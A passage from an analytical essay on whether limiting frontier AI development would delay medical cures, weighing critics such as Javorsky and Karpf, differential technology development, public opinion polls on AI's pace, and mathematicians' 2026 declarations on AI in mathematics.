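Some critics suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown would profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but that his concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and he was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf also argues that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic, for example by making its competitors adopt tests it already carried out.

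Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would not be independent if the AI industry's own funders paid them well, and that they would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic if they earned a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earned. He expects them to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

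Other commentators have described less obvious ways that AI companies could benefit from slowing down. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call for pacing may be sincere but points out that the leading companies could use the time to deal with problems caused by their rapid progress. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the largest model may not be the best way to win customers. A company that wants to spend less on the race has a reason to want its competitors to spend less too.

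The November essay answers part of this criticism. Amodei now asked for testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a power to block models, including Anthropic's. He also wrote that obeying such a law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes, and that individual states should be free to go further in most areas. These proposals are hard to explain as attempts to escape oversight. But Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is much shorter than the one he recommended for everyone, roughly as Karpf would have predicted.

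These arguments help opponents of limits less than they might think. Karpf does not want faster AI. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting companies write their own rules. A government could accept everything he says and impose a longer slowdown than Amodei wants. Self-interest can push companies towards caution, but they also profit when people believe that AI will soon cure most diseases. The forecast of cures within 5 to 10 years, which makes delay look so harmful, comes from the head of a company that sells AI.

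## The case that medicine does not need the fastest AI development

A slowdown looks much less harmful to anyone who doubts that faster AI would bring those cures. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky (2026) argues that superintelligence would not cure cancer, because a shortage of intelligence is not what holds treatment back. Javorsky is a physician who has conducted clinical trials and co-founded start-ups, and her father died of oesophageal cancer. She also directs a programme at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so she has a side in the dispute.

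Javorsky asks whether a lack of intelligence is blocking progress on any given hard problem and, if so, whether existing AI could supply what is missing. Like Pierson, she contrasts medicine with chess. Biology has no complete set of rules from which to compute a drug's effects, so researchers have to measure them in cells, animals and people.

Javorsky argued that AlphaFold, a possible counterexample to her view, owed its success as much to data as to AI. She was speaking on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the large technology companies. Scientists around the world had spent decades depositing protein sequences and structures in a single database, and AlphaFold learned how the two are related. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, published in August 2026, points out that cancer researchers have no such database. Measuring what is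 inside a cell kills it, so a biopsy shows a tumour at one moment but not how it evolves.

People who build medical AI accept part of this. Eric Kelsic, who runs the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people cure all disease. The tradeoff argument depends only on AI being a critical part. If stronger AI would bring a few good treatments two years sooner, slowing it down would still mean that some patients die who could have been saved, even if superintelligence could never cure cancer by itself.

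### Javorsky's evidence

Javorsky argues that the world has already tried adding medical knowledge, with little result. She writes that, by some estimates, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and only 73 days by 2020, yet cancer mortality barely improved and drug approvals stayed flat.

Peter Densen, an American professor of medicine, published the 73-day figure in 2011 as a projection, not a measurement. Doubling every 73 days would mean five doublings a year, so medical knowledge would grow 32-fold annually. The number of biomedical papers grows by a few per cent a year.

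Javorsky is also too gloomy about results. The US cancer death rate, adjusted for age, has fallen by about a third since 1991, although much of that fall came from people giving up smoking. The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), approved about 24 new drugs a year in the 2000s and about 50 a year between 2018 and 2024. But progress has been very uneven. Javorsky remembers reading a five-year survival rate of 20% for oesophageal cancer when her father fell ill in 2011. When she looked again 14 years later, it was 21.9%.

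A more modest version of her claim is easier to defend. The cost of developing a new drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law because it is the reverse of Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips. But *Must AI cure cancer?*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours faster technological progress, treats the same trend as a reason to want more AI. It argues that cancer research produces more data than any human team can integrate, and that companies waste most of their money on molecules that fail. It cites a Goldman Sachs analysis of roughly 100 drug candidates developed with AI, which put their overall success rate at about 10%, compared with 6% historically.

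Eroom's law does not show which of them is right. The publication of more papers than anyone has time to read may be a sign that researchers lack the intelligence to use what they know. But the candidates in the Goldman Sachs analysis came from existing AI, which Javorsky wants to spend more on.

She also blames incentives. Researchers used AI to find the antibiotic halicin and published the results in 2020, but patients still cannot get it. In a summary of her essay, Javorsky says this is because antibiotics make too little money, not because the science failed. But halicin had only worked in mice, and she says in the same summary that 97% of cures in mice fail in humans. Low profits do discourage companies from testing new antibiotics, and a better AI model would not change what hospitals pay for them. It might help by making the drugs cheaper to develop.

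### Where the money would go

In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026), Javorsky said investors put too much into computing power and too little into measuring biology and building large, high-quality datasets. She admires UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about twenty years using scans and detailed blood tests. In her essay, she contrasts the budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main public funder of cancer research in the United States, with private spending on superintelligence. TIME's *How AI Can Beat Cancer* (2026) makes a similar comparison for venture capital, which funds young companies.

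| Spending | Amount | Who decides where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Institute, 2025 | $7.2 billion | US Congress |
| Building superintelligence, 2026 (Javorsky's projection) | $540 billion | Mostly large technology companies |
| Venture capital for AI start-ups, 2025 (TIME) | Over $200 billion | Venture investors |
| Venture capital for biopharma, 2025 (TIME) | About $26 billion | Venture investors |

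Javorsky's $7.2 billion figure is correct, and it is 1.3% of $540 billion, as she says. But she compares one public agency that works on one group of diseases with private investment in a technology for every industry. The new data centres will also run office software and advertising. She leaves out drug companies, which spend well over $200 billion a year on research worldwide.

Javorsky writes that biotechnology's share of funding is at a 20-year low, though on the podcast she called it a 10-year low. A falling share doesn't mean that AI took the money. TIME's figures imply that venture capital totaled about $400 billion, of which AI start-ups received half and biopharma 6.5%. If the money invested in AI had not been spent at all, biopharma's share would have been 13% with the same amount of funding.

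If a law did stop companies from training larger models, they could spend the money they saved on ordinary data centres, debt repayment or share buybacks. None of it would reach the National Cancer Institute unless Congress raised the institute's budget. Venture investors might move some money into biotechnology, but they want high returns, and Javorsky's own account of medicine's incentives explains why they might look elsewhere. Medicine could even lose some funding. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that commercial AI companies are investing significantly in the life sciences. Those companies might cut back if their main business shrank.

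Governments could direct money to medicine themselves. TIME's article calls on Congress to set up a national biotechnology investment fund. A 1% levy on the $540 billion would raise $5.4 billion, three quarters of the National Cancer Institute's budget. Congress could do either without restricting AI, so Javorsky's figures are a stronger argument for spending more on medicine than for slowing AI.

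Hospitals face a more direct choice, because they buy AI from the same budget that pays for nurses and equipment. In a June 2026 commentary for the National Academy of Medicine, the medical AI researcher Hossein Estiri argued that patients lose out when a hospital buys AI that does not help them, since "Every dollar spent on AI that does not improve patient outcomes" could have paid for care that does. Opponents of limits make a similar argument about the harm to patients when AI arrives late. Clinicians also spend hours learning to use AI systems when they could have been seeing patients.

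Estiri cites a survey in which chief executives across industries said that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. He is less dismissive of programs that write a doctor's notes from the conversation with a patient. Studies covering more than 2.5 million uses found that they saved about 20 minutes a day and reduced burnout. But he classes this as automating clerical work, and says hospitals that bought only these programs had helped their staff without advancing their clinical mission. That seems a little harsh, since a less exhausted doctor may give better care. He advises hospitals to test each product on their own patients and to decide beforehand what results would lead them to stop using it.

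His argument supports careful purchasing and perhaps stricter rules for AI in clinics. It has little bearing on whether to pause training frontier models, because a hospital can waste money on a model already on the market.

### Slowing general AI and promoting medical AI

If intelligence matters less than data and incentives, a government might slow general AI while supporting specialised medical AI. This applies an idea that Bostrom proposed in 2002, differential technological development, which means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into an approach for funders and regulators. They note that it only works if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change its timing, and find that both are sometimes possible.

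In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up: safety features for a risky technology, defences against it, and substitutes for it. Specialised medical AI is a substitute. If it could deliver the same treatments as general AI, people would have one less reason to build general AI. But it does not make general AI safer, and companies and governments would still want general AI for profit and military power.

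Sandberg also reviewed past attempts to ban technologies. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible and expensive facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can impose and enforce the ban. Frontier AI needs huge data centres, which makes a ban more likely to work, but many people want it and no single authority controls it.

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Future of Life Institute executive director Anthony Aguirre (2023, last revised March 2025), proposes prohibiting AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. Aguirre would encourage what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of those properties or has it only to a limited degree. For example, a system that plays the board game Go better than any human is highly capable but can do nothing else. To speed up medicine, he would give powerful tools to existing biologists and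 chemists and do without "a million digital geniuses".

Aguirre admits in *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human on this proposal, that curing all diseases would take longer, and he calls this "a real cost". He considers the delay justified because even the best treatments would be of little use if AI led to a global conflict or the collapse of society. He also expects the loss to be surprisingly small with Tool AI. Barnett, who expects general agents to do far more for health than specialised models, would say that most of the benefit would be lost.

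The Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. According to its preamble, AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures that month.

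The signatories differed in how sure they were that medicine could do without stronger AI. In comments that Hardin (2026) collected in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the actor Stephen Fry said that people did not need superintelligence to get the most from AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said that systems able to surpass most people at most mental tasks could lead to solutions to major global challenges, but he wanted scientists to find out how to build them safely first.

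The statement does not specify how a prohibition would work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes one way. Countries would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They would also restrict research into better training methods, with exemptions for safe AI built for specific applications, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up some beneficial AI capabilities, possibly for decades.

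### Shared methods, chips and staff

Specialised and general models have much in common. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and ESM, a family of protein models, learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. Language models learn in much the same way from words. Latent Space's *ESM* reports that the protein models learned facts about protein structure and function without being shown them, and improved predictably as their developers used more computing power. Both kinds of model rely on the transformer, a design that Google researchers first built for translation.

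The staff overlap too. Alex Rives's team built the first ESM models at Meta, which also develops frontier models. Rives now heads science at Biohub, a research organisation funded by Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan. Javorsky said on the podcast that small companies and universities were developing her examples of useful medical AI. But *The Roadmap Forward*, the AI vs Cancer plan that accompanies her essay, lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and the chip company Nvidia among the organisations to support.

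In October 2025, the US Department of Energy announced two AI supercomputers for researchers in fusion energy, national defence and cancer treatment to share (Roytburg, 2025).

Medicine and general AI share chips and engineers, so a limit on general AI could help or hurt medicine depending on what it restricts. If companies had to stop training larger models while chip factories kept running, chips might become cheaper and some engineers might move to drug development. A limit on the supply of chips would instead make medical models more expensive, along with general ones. Restrictions on AI research could do more lasting harm, because medical researchers would lose general methods they might have borrowed. If such a restriction had stopped work on the transformer, it would have held back protein models as well as chatbots.

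### Where the boundary would lie

The simplest way to separate general from specialised AI is by the computing power used in training. Most biological models are small, but according to Epoch AI, the largest protein language models use about ten times as much computing power as the largest of the more specialised biological models. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B used about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. Its developers would have needed approval under Scher and colleagues' draft. ESM3, released in 2024, used slightly more than 10<sup>24</sup>, so a new model of that size would be illegal under the draft without an exemption.

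Regulators could exempt models according to their purpose. They would then have to decide how much non-medical data a medical model may be trained on, since a company could train a general model on a lot of biology and call it medical. Sorting models this way can be hard. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts both frontier language models and large biological models such as ESM3 in its "general-purpose" category.

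Specialised models may also be dangerous. Some predict how easily a virus will spread, which could help someone plan an attack. The Biden administration was worried about weapons, so it required companies to report biological models at a thousandth of the computing power it set for general ones. This was stricter on the specialised models that Javorsky and Aguirre want to promote, but Aguirre is mainly concerned about losing control of general AI.

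General agents make the boundary even harder to draw. A biologist can now ask an agent to search the literature for a target, run a structure-prediction program, write code to compare the results and suggest the next experiment. The general model does most of this work apart from the structure prediction. NTI says coding agents are lowering the barriers to computational biology. A limit on general models might therefore hurt a biologist who cannot write software more than a laboratory with its own programmers.

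Aguirre would allow systems made of several parts, provided that no single part comes close to human-level general AI and people can monitor and control the whole. He wants people to make the important decisions, and he wants quantitative guarantees that limit what the system can do on its own. Medical researchers would probably accept having to make the decisions, since they usually want to approve an experiment before paying for it. The guarantees are much harder to provide. Aguirre hopes that developers will one day prove mathematically that people can always shut a system down, but when he wrote, such proofs were possible only for quite short programs and simple properties.

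## How the argument is worded and how the public answers

People on both sides of this dispute choose words that assume part of their conclusion. When Barnett debated his case with readers in 2026, one objected to his saying that heavy regulation of AI would do harm, though that reader was willing to speak of a cost in human lives. People expect a much better justification for a policy that harms someone than for one that fails to help, so calling a late cure a harm makes a slowdown harder to defend.

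### Harm or lost benefit

Barnett answered that if someone holds a gun to a surgeon's head and the patient dies for lack of an operation, the gunman has plainly harmed the patient. He argued that a government does the same when it forces companies to stop work that would have produced a cure. A person who chooses not to work on medicine, he said, harms nobody.

The critic replied that whether patients have been harmed does not depend on the use of force. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without using force. If someone forces a scientist to retire a year before she would have found a cure, the scientist has a grievance, but the people she might have saved cannot sue anyone, and most of us would say the disease killed them. On this view, nobody has a right to a discovery that hasn't been made, except perhaps when taxpayers have already paid for the work.

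Barnett didn't see why lawsuits mattered. In his view, if he died of cancer because someone had blocked the cure, what people called it would make no difference.

Barnett is right for anyone who decides by counting deaths, since a death from delay counts as much as any other. The wording matters only to people who hold governments to a stricter standard when they inflict harm than when they withhold help, and those people need a baseline to tell the two apart. Barnett compares patients under a pause with patients in a world where companies carry on undisturbed, while the critic compares them with patients as they are today. Neither baseline is neutral, and the critic admitted that even using the word "cost" means treating one policy as the default.

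The distinction between causing harm and failing to help may weaken Barnett's argument more than he acknowledges. An AI company that caused a catastrophe would resemble the critic's example of a real harm, a factory whose emissions give people cancer, while a government that delayed a cure would only have failed to help. Anyone who accepts the distinction therefore has another reason for caution about AI. The gunman also has no good reason to stop the surgeon, whereas a government that restricted AI because it feared a catastrophe would be more like someone stopping an operation because the equipment might burn down the hospital.

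The surgeon example fits some limits on AI better than others. If a regulator orders a hospital to switch off a program that is helping to treat patients, those patients lose care that has already begun, much like a patient on the operating table. A pause in training, by contrast, withholds treatments that haven't been invented from people who can't yet be identified.

### One word for many systems

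The word "AI" covers a program that predicts protein shapes, a chatbot and a superintelligence that does not exist. One sentence in Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* refers to several of these. Altman writes that people soon go from being amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph to wondering when it will write a novel, and from being amazed that it can make life-saving diagnoses to wondering when it will develop the cures.

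This is a fair description of how expectations rise, but it is weak evidence about cures because diagnosis and cure are very different problems. A program can learn to recognise a tumour from thousands of scans that doctors have already labelled, but for an incurable disease there are no successful cures to learn from.

Journalists can do the same without meaning to. In September 2025 The Independent reported Altman's suggestion that AI might cure cancer if it had enough computing power. The article then described discoveries that researchers were already making with AI, starting with those at Google DeepMind. A reader could easily take DeepMind's results as support for Altman's forecast, even though he runs a different company.

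Philosophers call it equivocation when an argument seems to work only because a word changes meaning partway through. The claim that restricting AI delays medical progress can do this with the word "AI". Avoiding the error requires checking which system produced the medical advance and whether the proposed limit would stop that system. AlphaFold's success is a good reason not to restrict AlphaFold, but a pause on frontier models would not restrict it.

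Some of the credit for protein models extends to chatbots, since the two share methods and chips. Barnett argues that general agents will do more for health than specialised models, and he gives a reason for the connection, so he isn't equivocating. Critics of AI can also equivocate, for example when they cite a chatbot's invented facts as a reason to distrust a program that reads scans.

### Cancer or tutoring

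In "Abundant Intelligence", a short post about data centres published on 23 September 2025, Altman set the goal of building a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. With ten gigawatts, he wrote, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on earth a personal tutor. He added that if computing power ran short, people would have to choose which to put first, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build".

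Altman says "maybe" about the cure, but he is less tentative about the need to choose between cancer and tutoring. Computing power can be reused. A data centre used for cancer research for two years could be used for tutoring in the third, so a shortage would mean that one of the two came later. And if Javorsky is right that the missing ingredient is data, there is no reason to think that ten gigawatts would be enough to cure cancer.

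Altman also left out the other uses of computing power. A week after the post, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. Altman wrote in *Sora update #1* that users made far more videos than the company expected, many of them for very small audiences. A company short of computing power could delay a video app before it delayed a cure for cancer, so someone who opposes a new data centre isn't necessarily choosing between sick people and schoolchildren.

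Three days after the July letter on pacing, OpenAI gave a less dramatic reason to build. *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes abundance as both part of the company's mission and "the economic engine that drives our business".

### Illness and metaphor

In the title of her June 2026 article, Pierson sets her own risk of cancer against the speed of AI, presenting them as a forced choice. Amodei, whose father died of hepatitis C, and Javorsky, whose father died of oesophageal cancer, have also drawn on illness. All three favour some kind of limit on AI. On the other side, Barnett asked readers to imagine him dying of a cancer that someone had stopped others from curing.

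Personal experience makes it hard to accuse these writers of not caring about patients. It also shows what a few years can mean to a family, but not whether a slowdown would delay the next drug, which is the point in dispute.

Metaphors have some of the same effect. Bostrom preferred to compare building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, where waiting doesn't change the odds. A heart patient who waits gets sicker, but surgeons may improve their technique in the meantime, and supporters of a slowdown hope safety research will bring a similar improvement.

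The patient in the surgery comparison could be each person now alive or humanity as a whole. Each person has a fatal condition, as Bostrom argues, but humanity does not, because children replace their parents. Someone who counts only the people alive today will prefer the surgery comparison, while someone who mainly wants the human species to survive will find roulette the better one. Bostrom says whom he is counting, but anyone who repeats the metaphor without doing so has skipped the main ethical disagreement.

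Driving metaphors have the same weakness. Trump describes braking in a race with China, which the slower driver loses, while Häggström describes braking on a foggy road near a canyon.

### Polls on the speed of AI

In a September 2026 poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, according to Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

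The company heads' call for a slowdown earlier that month does not explain the result. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had already reported that 63% held this view and 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly. YouGov (2026) found similar majorities in May and June.

These pollsters did not mention any downside to going slower, and they left respondents to decide what "too fast" meant. Many were probably thinking about work. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said it of promoting technological innovation. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that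 his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could think AI was moving too fast and still want new drugs as soon as possible.

### Polls that mention a cost

Some pollsters have asked people about tradeoffs. A Harris poll reported in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) asked the question closest to the tradeoff argument, mentioning delayed "breakthroughs". AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) gives the sample size. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported a Gallup question about slower development. Verasight, in *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up*, gave respondents a reason for each side, and Fox News mentioned competition with China.

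| Poll | Sample | Cautious answer | Faster answer | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, January 2024 | 1,000 US adults | Slow down because of safety risks: 47% | Speed up for better lives and a richer economy: 24% | 29% |
| Harris for Axios, May 2025 | 2,123 US adults | Go slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs: 77% | Go quickly to speed breakthroughs, even with mistakes: 23% | None |
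| Gallup, from Vigers and Lall, 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Develop AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% | 11% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% | None |

The cautious answer won on all four questions, but its lead was smallest in the Verasight poll, which had the most balanced wording and let people take neither side. Harris made the cautious answer very attractive by having respondents choose between getting AI that worked the first time and accepting mistakes. Gallup asked about keeping rules without saying which ones, and a person can want rules on data security without wanting any slowdown. None of the four questions mentioned cures, so "breakthroughs" might have meant cancer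 drugs to one respondent and better phones to another.

Support for a halt also depends on the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a polling group sympathetic to safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, a policy close to a pause. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 66% chose the standards and 21% chose the ban. Supporters and opponents of a pause could therefore both cite this poll as evidence that the public agrees with them.

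The wording of a pause also affects support, though less. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it. YouGov had found support of 58% to 61%, and Elsey and Moss thought their more neutral wording might explain the gap. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe.

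Specific trade-offs can change answers much more. A Politico poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* found that 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill and to 12% if it added $50. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,036 people by the nonprofit Fathom, in which support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% if it meant the United States would cede control.

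Support for slowing AI might fall if pollsters told people that cancer patients would wait longer for treatment. The argument that China could take the lead in AI offers a partial test, because it also gives people a reason to go faster. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 percentage points, to 33%, after respondents considered this threat. Half still preferred limits. People may care more about a sick relative than about China, but they may also doubt that slower AI would delay the relative's treatment.

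Two polls found older people warier of AI than younger people, although on Bostrom's reasoning they should be keener on speed because they have less time to wait for cures. In the Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to go slowly, compared with 63% of millennials. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Fox News found the opposite, with voters under 30 more inclined to caution than those over 64, though its mention of China may have affected older voters more. Older people who are wary may not expect AI to extend their lives, or they may be thinking of their grandchildren.

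Many of these opinions are probably loosely held. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their top two political issues. A majority can legitimately decide that a delay is worth accepting, but its members have no special knowledge of how long the delay would be. These polls also cover only Americans, while a delayed drug would affect patients in other countries too.

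### Whether the promise of cures changes minds

The best direct evidence on how people respond to medical promises about AI comes from small discussion groups. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Respondents did not believe many of the claims about rapidly improving health and longevity in a script that made the optimistic case, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). By contrast, an account of the attack on Hugging Face persuaded many who had dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation.

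Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for safety rules, so it had less reason to write a good script for the other side. The optimistic script also promised abundant food, a booming economy and endlessly patient tutors, and a modest claim about one disease might have done better.

The scepticism extends beyond these groups. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 56% of Americans distrusted government and technology leaders who said that AI would bring economic gains for everyone, while 36% trusted them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people were divided about AI's effects on health care. Existing tools may be winning some acceptance, though that is far from expecting AI to cure cancer. Gallup found in 2026 that the share of Americans who thought AI gave worse medical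 advice than people did had fallen by five points, mostly because more of them now thought its advice was about as good.

A survey experiment could separate the effect of a promise from that of people's existing opinions, because researchers decide at random who hears it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, others read about present harms such as bias, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about survival raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms.

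Hoes and Gilardi studied whether talk of extinction distracts people from other problems. They did not test whether hearing about cures makes people less willing to slow AI down, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that does. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close. Its respondents compared two hypothetical regulations that differed in who wrote them, whether they were national or international, and whether they were meant to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation. However, "innovation" is as vague as "breakthroughs", and respondents did not have to accept a later treatment in return for more safety.

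A better experiment would describe the same slowdown to everyone and vary only the medical delay. One group might be told that new cancer drugs would arrive two months late, another five years late, and a third nothing about medicine. Researchers would also need to ask whether people believed the figure, since someone who thinks the cures are hype has no reason to change their answer because of a delay.

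## Whether limits on AI in one field hold back another

A survey question about later cancer drugs presupposes that a limit on AI would delay them. It would do so only if it slowed the AI that medicine uses, which is the first step in the tradeoff argument. A halt in training frontier models would plausibly have that effect, but rules that a single discipline makes for itself, such as those mathematicians called for in 2026, are less likely to.

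### Four routes into medicine

Advances in AI can reach medicine from other fields in at least four ways, and a limit on AI in one of those fields affects medicine by blocking one or more of them.

Limits on AI in one field affect other fields most widely when those fields share a model. A company trains one general model and sells it to banks, software firms and hospitals. If a cap on training delays the next model, a cancer researcher also waits longer for the improvement, even if the cap was meant to prevent cyberattacks.

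Skills may also carry over from one subject to another. Training a model on mathematics may make it better at planning an experiment or spotting a mistake in a statistical analysis. In that case, less mathematical training would give biologists a worse assistant.

Results in one field can become tools in another, though very few theorems are ever used in medicine. In 2006 Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao published theorems showing that a computer can often reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary. By 2017 the FDA had cleared MRI products that used the idea to shorten scans. If the theorems had come a year later, the faster scans might have too, even with eleven years in between.

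Finally, fields share chips, money and staff, which is why a limit can help medicine as well as hurt it.

| Restriction | Shared models | Skills that carry over | Results as tools | Chips, money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norms for publishing AI proofs | No effect | No effect | Some results come out later but are easier to use | Companies spend a little more on writing up |
| Companies stop testing hard mathematical problems on unreleased models | No effect | Little effect if training continues | Fewer new theorems | Frees some computing power |
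| Mathematicians refuse to work with an AI company | Little effect | Little effect | Fewer people explain the company's proofs | The company loses some expertise |
| Cap on training frontier models | Delays the next model for every field | Delays better reasoning | Delays whatever the next model would have found | May free chips and staff, or reduce investment |
| Limit on the supply of chips | Delays the next model and raises the price of using current ones | Delays better reasoning | Delays results | Makes medical models more expensive too |

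A cap on frontier training would block several ways AI could advance medicine, while a norm on publishing AI proofs would restrict almost nothing that medicine depends on. The objection that limits on AI would lead to lost cures is therefore much weaker against the norm than against the cap.

### What the mathematicians asked for

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists and other scholars met at Leiden University to discuss how automation was affecting mathematics. A smaller group then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). They asked mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for every result they publish, and find and credit the earlier work behind it. They also asked professional societies to insist on peer review and oppose the use of authors' work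 as training data without consent. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

Some of the reasons were practical. Journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could check, according to *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026). Companies also kept their methods private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three competition problems, but the methods did not appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

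The newsletter Silicon Reckoner pointed out that the declaration does not call for a ban on AI. The declaration does openly accept delay in one place. Alper and colleagues advise mathematicians to ask whether a small or non-proprietary system would do, and if not, to consider whether protecting the discipline's values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". Each mathematician would make that choice about their own results. Alper and colleagues also ask governments to regulate the AI industry, citing warfare, surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage. Such regulation could affect medicine, but they do not specify a law.

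On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal AI system had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the proof shows that they can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's highest prize, published a declaration. Tao posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), and it had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

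The medallists complained that AI companies were using famous problems as benchmarks for their products. Mathematicians value such problems because working on them leads to understanding, and a company that rushes out a solution leaves no time to isolate the new ideas or cite the old ones. The medallists feared that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". They wanted mathematicians, companies and society to deal with this urgently but proposed no particular limit. They also said that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine mathematical study. Howlett recalled in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao himself had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

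A more definite request came at the end of the month. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an advisory board, and they set up an independent one instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Hairer, one of its nine members, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that they were unpaid and had signed nothing restricting what they could say in public. AGMAI stated in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it has no power over any company. Its first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release a large number of new results.

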